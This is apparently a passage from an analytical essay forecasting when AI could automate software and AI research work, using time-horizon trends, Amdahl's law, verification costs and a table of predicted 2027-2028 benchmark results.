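One of the update's simpler methods extrapolates AI's research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, from the recent pace of progress, and gives a date of July or September 2027. This assumes that a pace measured on easily checked tasks also applies to a skill that is hard to check, and METR had warned that Anthropic's index may exaggerate improvement. If taste improved only half as fast, the wait would double and the date would move to between spring and summer 2028. Because the original date is so close, even a serious bottleneck adds less than a year. Other extrapolations in the update use evidence closer to ordinary work. Anthropic's records of how much of its research AI automates point to late 2027, and employees' estimates of their own speed-up point to mid-2028.

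*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives separate forecasts for easily checked software tasks and for AI research. Its author expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon is 2,000 to 20,000 hours on easily checked software and 40 hours on messy research, a horizon factor of 50 to 500. Under the same-rate reading, agents would close even that gap in 20 to 32 months, so a forecaster who expects a much longer wait has to assume a slower rate or some further obstacle.

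### From tasks to jobs

A job contains many tasks, and the ones AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole job gets done. If a share *s* of the work takes as long as before and the rest goes *k* times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

If messy work takes up a share *s* of a job and AI speeds up only the clean work, by a factor of *k*, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of their time on messy work that AI doesn't help with, and AI makes the rest ten times faster. A ten-hour job then takes three hours of messy work and 42 minutes of clean work, for an overall speed-up of 2.7. Making the clean work 100 times faster raises the overall speed-up only to 3.3. Doubling the speed of the messy work instead raises it to 4.5.

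Under the same-rate reading, the engineer's speed-up would stay near 3 throughout the delay, then rise as agents took over the messy 30%. Under the separate-bottleneck reading, it would stay near 3 for longer, perhaps many years. During that time, benchmark scores could keep rising with little effect on output.

The formula can also be used to check large claims. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If they meant that they do their existing work 12 times as fast, at most 8% of that work could still be going at its old pace. Either AI already helps with most of their messy work, or the estimate is too high, or they are counting extra output that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to produce.

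METR's timelines model uses the strictest version of the law, in which automated tasks take no time and the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*). It assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, which implies a labour speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times. At 99% automation, the speed-up is 100 times. Because research also needs compute, METR raises labour to a small exponent, around 0.2 in the middle of its assumed range. A 100-fold gain in labour would then increase research output only about 2.5-fold if compute stayed constant.

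The limit of 1/*s* assumes that the messy share is fixed, but employers can change it. They can write tests for work that people used to judge by eye, keep backups so that mistakes can be undone, or record what experienced staff know. If a company turned a third of the engineer's messy work into clean work, the speed-up would rise from 2.7 to 3.6. If the reorganisation took 5% of the original working time, the speed-up would fall to 3.

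Some work is hard to treat this way. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* says that plenty of backups can make most mistakes reversible in data analysis, but not in military operations. He thinks many jobs lie in between, and that automating them may depend on how much money it saves, how well organised past data is, and whether people try to protect the jobs.

People can also replace some messy work with cheap clean work. For example, a researcher who can run only one of twenty possible experiments needs good judgment to choose it, but with enough agents and computing power they could run all twenty. METR leaves out this substitution to keep its forecast conservative, while the AI Futures Project allows a little of it.

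On the other hand, the formula overstates the speed-up when AI creates new work. If checking the agents' output took 10% of the engineer's original time, the speed-up would be 2.1 instead of 2.7. Checking also affects which tasks are worth handing over. If a person has to redo the work whenever the agent fails, then, ignoring the agent's cost, delegation saves time only when the success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task would take a person. The break-even success rate is 10% when checking takes a tenth as long as the task, but 80% when it takes 80% as long, as it might for a legal argument that someone has to research from scratch. So messy work, which is already harder for agents, often also requires a higher success rate, and forecasts based on 50% horizons leave out that requirement.

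### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

The two readings imply different results on existing measures. In the table, the horizon on clean tasks doubles every 3.6 months under both readings. The horizon on messy tasks also doubles every 3.6 months under the same-rate reading, but every 7.2 months if a bottleneck halves the rate. The table's success rates are based on the illustrative curve, which may fit the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index poorly.

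| Measure | Latest in 2026 | End of 2027: same rate / half rate | End of 2028: same rate / half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal 80% horizon | 16 min | 4.3 hours / 1.1 hours | 44 hours / 3.4 hours |
| OpenAI's success on 4–8-hour tasks | 35% | 86% / 64% | 98% / 83% |
| Remote Labor Index | 16% | 78% / 45% | 96% / 69% |

The success rates predicted by the two readings differ more at the end of 2027 than a year later, when agents would pass most of these tasks in either case. To distinguish the readings by success rate by 2028, forecasters would need tasks that take people days or weeks. The horizon has no such ceiling, and the ratio between the two predicted horizons grows from 4 to 13 over the same year. If the internal 80% horizon doubles only every 19 months, it would be 27 minutes at the end of 2027 and 42 minutes a year later. A change in the tasks that researchers hand over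 could distort OpenAI's figures, as it may have in 2026.

The most dramatic forecasts are a poor test of the two readings. Naam says that influential forecasts have AI completing tasks that take people years by 2027. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, METR's 50% horizon would reach only about three months of work by the end of that year, and OpenAI's internal 80% horizon about half a day. So a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027 only if progress accelerates well beyond the present trend, or if automation needs much shorter horizons than these forecasters once assumed. If none arrives by the end of 2027, the same-rate reading could still be right.

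A deliberate slowdown could also delay the dates, and Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes there won't be a substantial one. If AI companies paused training for six months, both horizons would fall behind the table even if the penalty hadn't changed. Forecasters should therefore compare growth on messy work with growth on clean work over the same months. For example, if both horizons grew only eightfold in 2027, they would fall short of the projection, but the result would still be consistent with the same-rate reading.
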